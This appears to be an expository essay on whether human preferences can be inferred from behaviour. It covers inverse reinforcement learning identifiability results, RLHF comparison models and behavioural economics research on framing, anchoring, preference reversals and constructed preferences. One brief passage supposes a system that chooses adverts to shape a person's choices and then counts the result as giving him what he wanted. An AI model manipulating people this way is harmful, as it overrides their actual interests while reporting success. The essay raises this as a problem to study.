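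We might know someone like the weak-willed man. The other three accounts become absurd when we extend them to everything he does, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. On the indifferent account, he wants nothing at all. The greedy account gives him a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, which means he wanted to burn his hand on the oven and to forget his sister's birthday. The anti-greedy account reverses those rewards, which means he has always chosen the worst option available.

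### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

In other fields, we deal with absurd theories that fit the data by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. They argue that the degenerate explanations are very simple by this measure.

We can generate the man's behaviour from any pair (p, R) that fits him by applying p to R, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for his behaviour. But we can turn that program into a degenerate pair by adding a line or two, such as "ignore the rewards and run this program". For example, if the shortest program takes 1,000,000 bits and the extra lines take 50, the degenerate pair takes 1,000,050 bits, and no other pair that fits him can be much shorter.

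The explanation of a person's choices that we would regard as true has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this takes much more information than the behaviour contains. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, affects what people will pay for something. A full account would have to quantify this bias and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. As further evidence, they mention that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one.

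A serious objection to the conjecture is that the true explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If the man's brain has one part that sets goals and another that pursues them, the shortest program for his behaviour might describe those parts. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true explanation, because they add lines to that program. The argument also seems to prove too much, since one could make the same move in physics with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, and physicists haven't given up on simplicity because of that.

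It's far from clear that a brain divides neatly into goals and planning, and if it doesn't, the shortest program won't contain the division we are looking for. The stakes also differ from those in physics. Two theories that predict all the same events serve most of a physicist's purposes equally well. But somebody who wants to help the man needs to know whether he likes cake, and the rival explanations disagree about that even though they predict the same behaviour.

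Armstrong and Mindermann have another result that doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so any explanation that fits the man has a mirror image of similar length in which he wants exactly the opposite. Small differences in length can matter. In the usual Bayesian version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, so 10 extra bits would make the mirror image about a thousand times less likely. But the mirror image needn't be any longer, since "take the highest reward" and "take the lowest reward" are equally long instructions.

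Length also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could invent a language in which the true explanation has the code "0" and every other explanation is enormously long. They restrict their theorems to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as finding the action with the highest reward, and they argue that reasonable languages can. A critic could suggest a language with short words for "desire" and "mistake". That might well work, but whoever designed it would have built in an understanding of people that didn't come from the man's behaviour. (Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rescue simplicity either, since the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the behaviour itself.)

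### How badly could a helper do?

Suppose a household robot has to decide how often to stock cake and knows nothing about how rational the man is. The robot's regret is the gap between the reward the man could have had and the reward he gets. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the robot follows, there is some possible reward function on which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

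Comparing R with its opposite, −R, shows why. Suppose that under R an evening with cake is worth 1 and an evening without it is worth −1. If the robot stocks cake on a fraction q of evenings, its average regret per evening is 2 × (1 − q) under R and 2 × q under −R. These add up to 2, the largest average regret possible under either, so at least one of them must be 1 or more. The same argument works in general because the two regrets always add up to the gap between the best and worst results under R.

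This is a bound on the worst case, so it doesn't mean the robot will probably do badly. If the robot is 99 percent confident that people don't spend their lives seeking out what they hate, it can stock the cake and expect to do well. But it can't get that confidence from the man's behaviour alone.

The complete record also includes what he would do under pressure. Suppose an advertising campaign gets him to eat two slices instead of one. The adverts may have changed what he wants, or they may have got him to act against what he still wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both kinds of explanation can fit his behaviour before and after the campaign. A system that assumes he is always rational will conclude that he wanted the second slice. If the system also chose the adverts, it can then count their effect as giving him what he wanted.

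### How do people manage it?

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't learn from observation. These "normative assumptions", as the paper calls them, are about which behaviour expresses a want and which is a mistake. Lewis's principles for interpreting Karl could serve as examples. A more everyday example might be that what someone says calmly at breakfast is a better guide to what he wants than what he does at ten in the evening.

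Where people share such assumptions, more data can settle their disputes. If two friends of the cake eater both trust the breakfast test, they only have to ask him at breakfast. But people don't share all such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people's choices violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So the man's own view of which evenings were mistakes may depend on whom he has talked to.

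We might be able to train a machine to predict very accurately whom people will judge irrational. But those judgements are further examples of human behaviour. Somebody still has to decide whether they determine what counts as a mistake, and whose judgements to use when people disagree.

### Would it help to see the man's inner workings?

Armstrong and Mindermann think all of a person's choices together might fix what the person wants. But a single choice can fit two exactly opposite reward functions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of kings and tens. Only the two remaining tens would beat her, and Bob is playing as though he has them. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence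 that he does have them.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is below one half. We could infer what she wants from this code only if the variable names mean what they seem to mean. A brain has no such names, so we would again need a prior view of which processes count as desires and which as estimates. With such a view, data about the brain could rule out many explanations that data about choices leaves open.

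We could also watch Alice play other hands, including some where she knows Bob's cards. In practice, we could usually tell from those hands which of the two she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but add that we would be making large normative assumptions in interpreting those hands too.

### Learning the biases from data

They still hope that some minimal assumptions about planners and rewards will let a machine infer the rest from enough data, and several research projects have tried to find such assumptions.

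One approach is to specify a short list of possible biases. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues wrote programs that infer a person's preferences together with particular flaws, such as planning only a few steps ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a 2019 attempt to learn the planner itself. The researchers behind it assumed that people are not too far from rational, so they started with a noisily rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. They also used supervised training, in which the machine learns how an agent plans from examples that include the agent's reward.

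If the assumed planner is wrong, the machine's output may not show it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes a method that assumes noisy rationality and a convention for choosing among equivalent reward functions. These assumptions give the method a single well-defined answer, but if the person doesn't choose as the model assumes, that answer need not be the person's actual reward function. More data would then only make the machine more confident in the wrong result.

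*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether passive observation can reveal confirmation bias, which it treats as a tendency to learn more from good feedback than from bad. It finds that a biased person in one environment behaves just like an unbiased person in an environment with rescaled feedback. For example, someone who gives each good cake from a bakery twice the weight of each bad one may keep going back just as an unbiased person would if the good cakes were twice as good. An experimenter who could control how good the cakes were might tell these people apart. So a better experiment may settle this question, provided we already agree that learning unevenly is a bias.

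Comparing people may also help. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) concerns reward models, which are trained on human judgements to predict which AI output people would prefer. The paper proves that, under certain technical conditions, a machine can separate the factors that ought to matter from the spurious ones. The proof requires that every person's judgements depend on all the factors that ought to matter, and that no spurious factor affects everybody. The method is a reasonable way to discover one rater's bias towards long answers. But the guarantee no longer applies if every rater shares that bias, and many of the biases that psychologists study are very widespread.

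### When we know exactly how he is biased

Suppose we know the man's bias precisely. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who discount the future hyperbolically. They give a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. Psychologists often find that this fits human behaviour better than exponential discounting, where each extra period of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion.

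In their example, a plan to join a gym and exercise is worthwhile in advance but not when the time comes to exercise, the same reversal as in Beshears and colleagues' calculation. Three people with the same reward function act differently here. One sticks to the original plan and exercises, another joins without foreseeing the change of mind and then goes home, and the third foresees it and never joins.

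Skalse and Abate prove that even with infinite data about such people and knowledge of their bias, their rewards can remain too ambiguous for a helper to plan for them without the bias. In the cake example, reward function A can stay as it was while B changes to 10 for ordering, −14 for eating and −20 for leaving. The man gives tomorrow half the weight of today. Ordering and eating is worth 6/2 = 3 to him under A and 10 − 14/2 = 3 under B, so he behaves the same way in both cases. A helper who thinks tomorrow deserves 0.9 of today's weight values the order at 5.4 under A and 10 − 12.6 = −2.6 under B, so the helper should place it under A and cancel it under B.

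For a person with ordinary exponential discounting, this kind of ambiguity made no difference until we changed the environment. Here, it affects what the helper should do even in the environment where we watched the person. The theorem covers nearly all environments in which every sequence of choices eventually ends, and it applies whenever the helper and the person put different weights on the next period. But it treats one environment at a time, so watching the person in several might still remove the ambiguity.

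### Asking people to compare behaviour

Researchers can show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer, instead of watching them act. AI developers often train systems on comparisons like these. Knox and colleagues ask what the comparisons would reveal if every possible pair of clips appeared infinitely often.

They find that the answer depends on how people compare clips. Most earlier work assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. For example, an agent might choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent shouldn't. Somebody who compares totals without error will rank a win above safety and safety above a loss in both cases, so nobody can tell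 from their answers whether the agent should gamble. Occasional errors would help if people made them more often when the totals were close, because the error rate would then indicate how close the totals are.

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead prefer the clip that departs less from the best possible decisions. They would then favour a clip of the gamble when gambling is wise, even if the agent loses. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this sort, whether or not they contain errors, would identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

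The proof assumes that people can recognise a good decision when they see one, which is more plausible for parking a car than for managing a pension fund. It also doesn't show that people judge in this way. To test this, Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from online workers who watched an agent make deliveries on a grid, and they report that the new model predicted the workers' answers better. That is one simple task, and they suspect that people can judge by decisions or by outcomes, depending on their training and on how they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can get people to answer in line with a chosen model. Where this works, the model's assumption becomes true of the people in the study, but we learn less about how they would have judged without that influence.

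### What uncertain choices reveal

We often learn the least about what people want from their easiest choices. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If tests were perfect, every doctor would treat the patients who were having one and send the others home, and we would learn nothing about how doctors weigh the two possible mistakes. Because tests are imperfect, doctors have to weigh the risk of treating someone who isn't having a heart attack against the risk of sending home someone who is, so we can learn about their preferences from what they choose.

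Let c be how bad it is to treat someone needlessly and 1 − c how bad it is to miss a heart attack. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who treats at 21 percent but not at 19 percent has a c of about 0.2, and regards a missed heart attack as about four times as bad as a needless treatment. Laidlaw and Russell prove that we can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, from ln(2/δ)/(d × ε) decisions, where d measures how common borderline cases are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then d is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If borderline cases are ten times rarer, it takes about 740 decisions, and if there are none, no number is enough.

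The method can also handle irrational doctors if we can say in what way they are irrational, which matters more than how irrational they are. If we know that a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best use of them, we can estimate c almost as easily. If we don't know what the doctor ignores, we need more decisions and a further technical condition. If all we know is that the doctor's decisions are close to the best, even infinite data won't determine c exactly.

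Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the observer knows how likely a heart attack is, given what the doctor sees, and that a correct decision is always better for the doctor than an incorrect one. The second assumption rules out a doctor who wants patients to die and is bad at bringing it about. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption, and with it a few dozen decisions can identify what the doctor wants, which Armstrong and Mindermann's complete record could not do for the person it described. It helps that hospitals can usually find out later whether a patient was having a heart attack, whereas we can't test whether the man should have eaten the cake unless we already have a view about what he wants.

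## Do people have preferences before they are asked?

Researchers who infer people's preferences from their choices usually assume that those preferences already exist. Since the 1960s, experiments by psychologists and economists have cast doubt on this assumption. People often reverse their answer when a question is put in a different form, even though the difference should not matter to them. The form of the question may distort a preference they already have, or they may have had no preference until the question prompted them to form one.

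### Six hundred lives, described twice

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain programme. Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain programme.

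No student saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, the wording must have decided the answer for at least half of them, since 72 − 22 = 50. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each extra life gained or lost matters less to them than the one before. If, for instance, the felt size of a gain or loss is its square root, saving 200 people counts for √200, or about 14, while a 1/3 chance of saving 600 counts for only about 8, so the certain programme looks better. Losing 400 counts for 20, while a 2/3 chance of losing 600 counts for about 16, so the gamble looks better.

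In 2014, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples from several countries, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. The effect was about half its original size (0.60 on a standard scale, against 1.13), or a gap of somewhat under 30 percentage points. It was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples, and it made little difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or in the United States or elsewhere. The psychologist David Mandel had suggested that the effect arose because readers might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. *Exactly*, a 2013 post by Joe and Leif on the blog Data Colada, reported that the effect survived more precise wording.

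It isn't clear that people are harder to sway on a subject they have thought about. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, put a version about COVID restrictions to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 points, which could easily be chance. But most of the 11 other estimates he considered from that year were at least as large as the one from the 36 samples. His gap was also larger among respondents who knew somebody who had died of COVID (about 20 points) than among those who didn't (6 points), though the first figure rests on only 134 people.

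As with the two wordings of the town's poll, more data has improved the estimate of the gap, which is smaller than the first study suggested. The data hasn't shown whether these people had a view about risking lives that one of the wordings obscured.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which the same person ranked two gambles differently depending on the question. In one pair, the safer gamble offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. They are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the long shot when asked to price each one separately. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants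 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer gamble.

Suppose a woman chooses a safer gamble over a long shot, but would sell the safer gamble for $4 and would not sell the long shot for less than $6. If her prices measure what the gambles are worth to her, her preferences are circular: she prefers the safer gamble to the long shot, the long shot is worth $6 to her, and $6 is more than the $4 the safer gamble is worth to her. *Preference Reversal* (Braga 2003) notes that the alternative is a failure of procedure invariance, the principle that two valid ways of asking for a preference should produce the same ranking. Slovic thought that each way of asking supplied its own cue. People who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, while people who choose focus more on their chance of winning.

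Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, suspected that the psychologists had run careless experiments. The abstract of their paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), describes experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They paid people according to their decisions and used a pricing procedure that gives sellers no reason to exaggerate. After a seller names her lowest acceptable price, the experimenter draws an offer at random, and if it is above her price she sells at the offer. If she overstates her price she gains nothing on any sale, and she may miss an offer she would have liked. The reversals survived. Of the times people chose the safer gamble, they priced the long shot higher 56 percent of the time without real payments and 70 percent of the time with them. (Later analysts have doubted that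 the payments made reversals more common, but hardly anyone doubts that people reverse.)

### Prices from a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, argued that anchoring can set people's initial valuations of ordinary goods. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same three researchers, describes how they sold wine, books, chocolates and computer equipment to business students. They turned the last two digits of each student's social security number into a price, so that 34 became $34, and asked whether the student would buy the product at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the bottom fifth valued a bottle of Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, compared with $27.91 for those in the top fifth.

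Once students had a first price in mind, they set the other prices sensibly in relation to it, giving better products higher prices. This is why the researchers speak of coherence as well as arbitrariness. An economist who raised the price of the wine would see sales fall in both groups, as textbooks predict, and could estimate a demand curve for each. But the economist could not learn from either curve what the wine was worth to the students apart from the number they began with.

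In 2014 Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List published a repeat of one of the original six experiments, in which people considered an arbitrary payment and then said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. The arbitrary payment had a much weaker effect than before, and it was not statistically significant. They also explained why readers should be cautious about any single surprising result. If researchers test 100 surprising hypotheses and 10 are true, typical methods might confirm 8 of the true ones and 5 percent of the 90 false ones, or between 4 and 5. More than a third of their discoveries would then be mistakes. If they repeated every successful experiment and kept only the results that held up again, about 97 percent of those would be true.

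Larger experiments can therefore measure how strongly arbitrary numbers influence the prices people give. A weaker influence would remove some of the evidence that people make up their valuations on the spot. But people's choices between gambles would still conflict with the prices they put on them, and economists would still have to explain why.

### Answers from people with no opinion

Political scientists studying opinion polls had encountered a more extreme possibility, that some people may have no preference before they are asked. Philip Converse (1964) used surveys that had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, including whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. *Position*, a paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) about the people who rate AI outputs, summarises his finding that, on several issues, a person's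 earlier answer was a poor predictor of the later one. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. Such answers are now called non-attitudes, and a common explanation is that people want to be cooperative or are afraid of looking ignorant.

People's answers might also differ between surveys because they change their minds, but a third survey can help to distinguish this from answering at random. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 200 have a firm opinion and 800 in effect toss a coin every time. Then 600 people will give matching answers in any two surveys, the 200 plus half of the 800. Suppose instead that everyone has an opinion, but each person has a 40 percent chance of switching sides between one survey and the next. Again, 600 will match in neighbouring surveys, but only 520 will match between the first and third, because people have had two chances to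 switch. On the question about power and housing, Converse found that answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, as the coin-tossing explanation predicts.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that crudely worded questions might explain why people's answers changed. Someone with a settled, moderate view about public housing could answer such a question either way, depending on how she read it that day. Repeating the question would not distinguish her from someone answering at random. Asking several different questions about housing could help, because the effects of wording should tend to cancel out when her answers are averaged, revealing a stable position only if she has a settled view.

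Not every unstable answer is random. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, an online post, discusses an old poll in which 36 percent of Americans would allow communist journalists to report freely from the United States. That figure rose to 73 percent when pollsters first asked whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. Klein and colleagues found the same kind of shift with North Korea as the other country. If people had answered at random, the order of the questions would have made little difference. It seems that the first question made people think about fairness, which they cared about but might not have considered otherwise. The political scientist John Zaller held that people usually have several considerations that bear on an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. On that view, the respondents had relevant considerations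 before the poll but had not yet ranked one policy above the other.

### Discovered or constructed?

By the 1990s nobody could reasonably say that all these effects came from bad experiments, and Plott offered a different defence of economists' theories. Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996, which holds that each person has coherent preferences that their decisions may at first fail to reveal. In this hypothesis, an unfamiliar task can produce every sort of bias, but with enough practice and enough at stake, people make considered choices that express what they wanted all along. Kahneman and Tversky had made a similar claim in 1979, that people normally correct such anomalies once they notice them. Sugden points out that they gave no evidence for it, and suspects it was a tactical concession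 to economists.

Slovic argued in a 1995 paper, "The construction of preference", that people form a preference while answering a question, from whatever the situation makes prominent, such as the size of a prize or the word "die". On his account, they don't already have a complete ranking of everything they might have to choose between.

Kahneman criticised Plott for assuming that rational choices need no explanation and using psychology to explain only mistakes. He compared this to a science of vision that explained only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a sign of distance, and they use the same sign when they judge distances correctly on a clear day. If he is right, the process that makes someone overprice a long shot may also be at work when her answers are consistent, so consistency alone does not show that she has uncovered a preference she already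 had.

The two accounts can still make different predictions. Take the students who first valued a bottle of wine at about $9 or about $28, and suppose they spend a year buying and drinking it. If they have a stable preference to discover, those with similar tastes should end up at the same price wherever they started. For example, they might halve their distance from $15 every month, so that the low group goes from $9 to $12 to $13.50 and the high group goes from $28 to $21.50 to $18.25. If they construct their preferences, there is no reason to expect the groups to meet, and each might settle at a different price. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes a model of this kind, in which preferences are malleable until a first decision "imprints" them and largely fixed afterwards.

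If a person's answers stop changing, that favours neither side. A more informative test is whether people who started from different cues come to give similar answers. Collecting a million more first answers would not help, because the two sides agree about those. Unless Slovic's side specifies in advance which cues matter and how much, almost any result will be compatible with its view. Even convergence would be, because people who practise in the same surroundings meet the same cues.

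### What practice does

Some of the evidence supports Plott. Collins and James (2015) note that reversals between choosing and pricing persisted despite everything Grether and Plott tried, but that James Cox and Grether made them less frequent in 1996. Cox and Grether had people price gambles repeatedly in auctions, with money at stake and feedback after every round. Feedback seems to matter in other experiments too. In 2006 Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker found that people who repeated the Allais gambles many times violated the standard axiom less often if they saw how each gamble turned out, but not otherwise.

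Other results are less favourable. In a series of tests, Sugden and his colleagues found that violations of the standard theory often persisted after people had repeated, paid experience of a task, sometimes in a market. Ariely and colleagues report that the influence of arbitrary numbers did not shrink as people gained experience with a product. Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer summarised their result in the title of a 2009 paper, "Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones". If experience only helped people discover preferences they already had, it might take time to remove inconsistencies, but it shouldn't create new ones.

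The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from List, who gave each volunteer at a trading-card show one of two souvenirs of similar value, picked at random, and then offered to swap it for the other. Suppose a share p of people prefer the first souvenir. Half the volunteers receive it, and a share 1 − p of them should want to swap. The other half receive the second souvenir, and a share p of them should want to swap. The total share who swap should be ½(1 − p) + ½p, which is one half whatever p is. In the results List published in 2003, about 45 percent of professional dealers swapped, close to that prediction. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors did, and hardly any of those who seldom traded.

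Perhaps people who don't mind parting with things become dealers. But List went back to some of the visitors months later and found that those who had been trading more were now readier to swap, so experience probably makes a difference. It is less clear what experience teaches them. In a 2004 study, List used mugs and chocolate bars, and the dealers again swapped about as often as the theory predicts. Trading baseball cards for years can't have taught them how much they like mugs, so it seems more likely that they had learned to be at ease with swapping.

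*Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) distinguishes value learning, in which people learn their own tastes, from institutional learning, in which they learn how a market or an experiment works. In an experiment published by Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard in 2010, participants who were made to give up what they had in a series of exchanges later showed no reluctance to swap. This points to institutional learning, because a few compulsory trades would presumably teach someone that trading is harmless, but not much about what they like.

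A defender of Plott can accept this. If fear of a bad deal was hiding people's preferences, then losing the fear lets them act on preferences they already had, and we should expect the near-even split among the dealers. But we should also expect it if the dealers have no preference between mugs and chocolate and have only lost the habit of holding on to things, since about half of them would swap if they chose on a whim. To tell these explanations apart, List would have had to offer the same dealers the same goods again and see whether each of them made the same choice.

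### Learning what the market thinks

Markets add another difficulty because people in them can see the price. Suppose the low and high groups of wine drinkers now buy in the same market, where the price is $15, and their valuations move toward $15. They may have discovered that the wine is worth about that much to them, or they may have started to treat the going price as what the wine is worth. Either process could produce the same sequence of figures, so a longer record from this market would not help us tell which one occurred.

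An experimenter could test whether people discover their preferences in a market or learn them from the price by changing the price. If we put half of the drinkers in a market where the wine costs $25, those who have discovered their preferences should still value it at $15, while those who are learning from the price should drift towards $25. Graham Loomes, Starmer and Sugden published a test like this in 2003. They found that people's bids tended to move towards the prices of earlier rounds, and they called the idea that the market was forming people's valuations the shaping hypothesis. A high price can be evidence that a wine is good, as Plott's defenders might say, but it isn't evidence that a gamble is good when the odds are printed on the ticket.

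*Preference Discovery*, a paper about how people learn their own tastes, argues that someone's choices can settle into a consistent ranking that differs from their underlying preferences, and that the mistake can last a lifetime. The tastes most likely to stay undiscovered are for things we rarely encounter or expect to dislike. A woman who hated her first olive at the age of eight and has refused olives ever since has chosen consistently, but she might come to enjoy them if we persuaded her to eat twenty more. Her enjoyment would not show whether she had liked olives all along or had acquired the taste by eating them.

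This matters for policy because governments sometimes use surveys to value things that nobody buys, such as a cleaner lake. Braga and Starmer explain that the experiments cast doubt on these surveys, because the survey methods rest on the standard theory of preference. If Plott is right, the anomalies are errors in what people say, and a survey that gave people some practice might reduce them. But if people practice in a mock market, the survey may measure the effect of that market's prices. Researchers also couldn't check the results against the answers of experienced buyers, because nobody buys clean lakes.

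### Which preferences are already there?

Some preferences are probably settled before people are asked about them, and others are not. Most people who take their coffee without sugar knew this before anybody asked, but most people have no view about how much they would need to be paid to hear thirty seconds of an unpleasant noise. We can often find out whether a particular preference is settled.

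One way is to show people both of their answers. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions at once. In the first, most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. In the second, most preferred a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Both of these choices were made by 73 percent of the students, and only 3 percent made the opposite pair. Yet the popular pair adds up to a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, with the same odds, wins $250 or loses $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to another 86 students, all of them chose the better pair. The discovered preference hypothesis seems right here, because these people wanted more money before anyone asked and had failed to see which options would give it to them.

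The disease problem seems to come out differently. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman says that he and Tversky had informally confronted people with their conflicting answers to it. They were "dumbfounded", he writes, and had no strong feeling that either wording was closer to what they really preferred. He contrasts this with a problem about a theatre-goer who has lost either a ticket or the same amount in cash. People who first say they wouldn't replace the ticket often change their minds after considering the lost cash, but those who consider the cash first say they would buy a ticket and stick to that when the ticket is what is missing. These were informal observations, and a larger study could check them. If they hold up, people have a settled answer about the ticket and none about the disease. (Whether an observer may treat one wording as more trustworthy when the person doesn't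 is a separate problem.)

Ghafouri and colleagues collect several other tests from survey research. A genuine preference should stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predict what the person does, and fit with their related attitudes. Someone whose answers fail all of these tests probably has no preference to report. A constructed preference tends to fall in between. A person who picks one option in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference for it if her answers vary with considerations she cares about. If they vary with which option is listed first, the 75 percent reflects the order of the options more than her preference.

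These tests can go wrong in both directions. A woman who understands "helpful" to mean "informative" will rate advice very consistently, but a researcher who meant "comforting" will misread all her ratings. A student whose first price for wine came from a social security number may repeat it a month later because that price has stuck. Evidence from before the question, such as what the student used to pay for wine, is a better way to find out whether the preference already existed.

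The answer can also depend on what a preference is. Suppose a man has never thought about whether he would rather lose his sight or his hearing, but would say "hearing" whatever the day, his mood or the wording of the question. Guala would presumably say that he already has the preference, while someone who thinks a preference is an evaluation the person has actually made would say that he forms it when we ask. In the disease problem, people who are swayed by the wording have no single preference even on Guala's account, because what they are disposed to choose depends on whether we mention lives saved or deaths.

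## Which choices count when the wording changes the answer?

People whose answers depend on the wording may have no single disposition to choose, but somebody may still have to act on their behalf. Suppose an employer wants the pension rule that suits its staff best, and finds that 40 percent of new employees enrol when they have to opt in, while 80 percent stay enrolled when they have to opt out. The employer can't just go by what employees choose, because some would choose differently depending on the rule. It could count only some of their choices, or try to work out what they would choose if the rule had no influence on them. It could also stop trying to satisfy their preferences and aim at something else.

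### Choices that never change

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count one option as better than another for a person only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, in any admissible frame. Suppose an employee stays out of the plan under the opt-in rule and stays in under the opt-out rule, but always picks a cheap fund over an identical fund with higher fees. By this criterion, the cheap fund is better for her, but whether she is better off in the plan is unsettled. They think choices arguably deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reflect anything else, so when choices conflict, a planner has to accept the ambiguity rather than look for a hidden preference to resolve it.

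The criterion never ranks options in a circle. Suppose a buyer who sees two cars at a time picks A over B, B over C and C over A. When he sees all three, he has to pick one, say A. The criterion then doesn't rank C over A, because that would require that he never pick A when C is available. It still ranks A over B and B over C, but it doesn't rank A over C, since he picked C when those were the only two. If he picked B or C from the three instead, a different one of the original three rankings would drop out.

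In this example, an extra observation left us with fewer verdicts, and extra frames have the same effect. If we have seen somebody choose in only one frame, and she chose consistently, we may have a verdict on nearly every pair of options. Another frame can remove verdicts, because she may choose differently in it, but it can't restore any, because "never" has to hold in the old frames too. If each new frame overturns 5 percent of the remaining verdicts, about 60 out of 100 will be left after ten more frames and 36 after twenty. The lost verdicts were wrong by the criterion's standard, so we learn something, but the employer ends up with less advice. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if we included every conceivable situation, inconsistency might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide".

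Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow a planner to exclude some frames, such as those that confuse or manipulate people. Data can help identify these frames. If most employees who read a certain enrolment form can't say afterwards what they signed, few people will insist on counting the choices they made with it. But sometimes nobody is confused, as when a person reverses her earlier plan once a reward is within reach. Some people would trust the earlier choice because she made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because she can only appreciate the reward properly when it is in front of her. "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", Bernheim and Rangel write. We could ask her which choice to count, but her answer may also depend on when we ask.

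Deciding what counts as a frame takes judgement too. We could remove every inconsistency by describing the options in enough detail, so that "enrolling under opt-in" and "enrolling under opt-out" count as different options. But each option would then appear in only one decision, and we could learn nothing from that decision about any other. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else chose for the person. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for someone, so its colour belongs to the option. The time at which that person makes the choice herself does not carry over to the planner's choice, so they treat it as part of the frame. They accept that other analysts may classify features differently.

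### What people who resist the default prefer

To apply this criterion, the employer would need to know what each employee does under both rules, but it normally sees each of them under only one. Goldin and Reck show how much it can learn anyway, given four assumptions:

- The rule doesn't change how much an employee values being in the plan.
- Which rule an employee faces is unrelated to what she would choose under each, as when the employer assigns the rules at random.
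- Anyone who would make the same choice under both rules prefers what she chooses.
- The default pulls everyone it affects towards itself, so nobody enrols only when she has to opt in.

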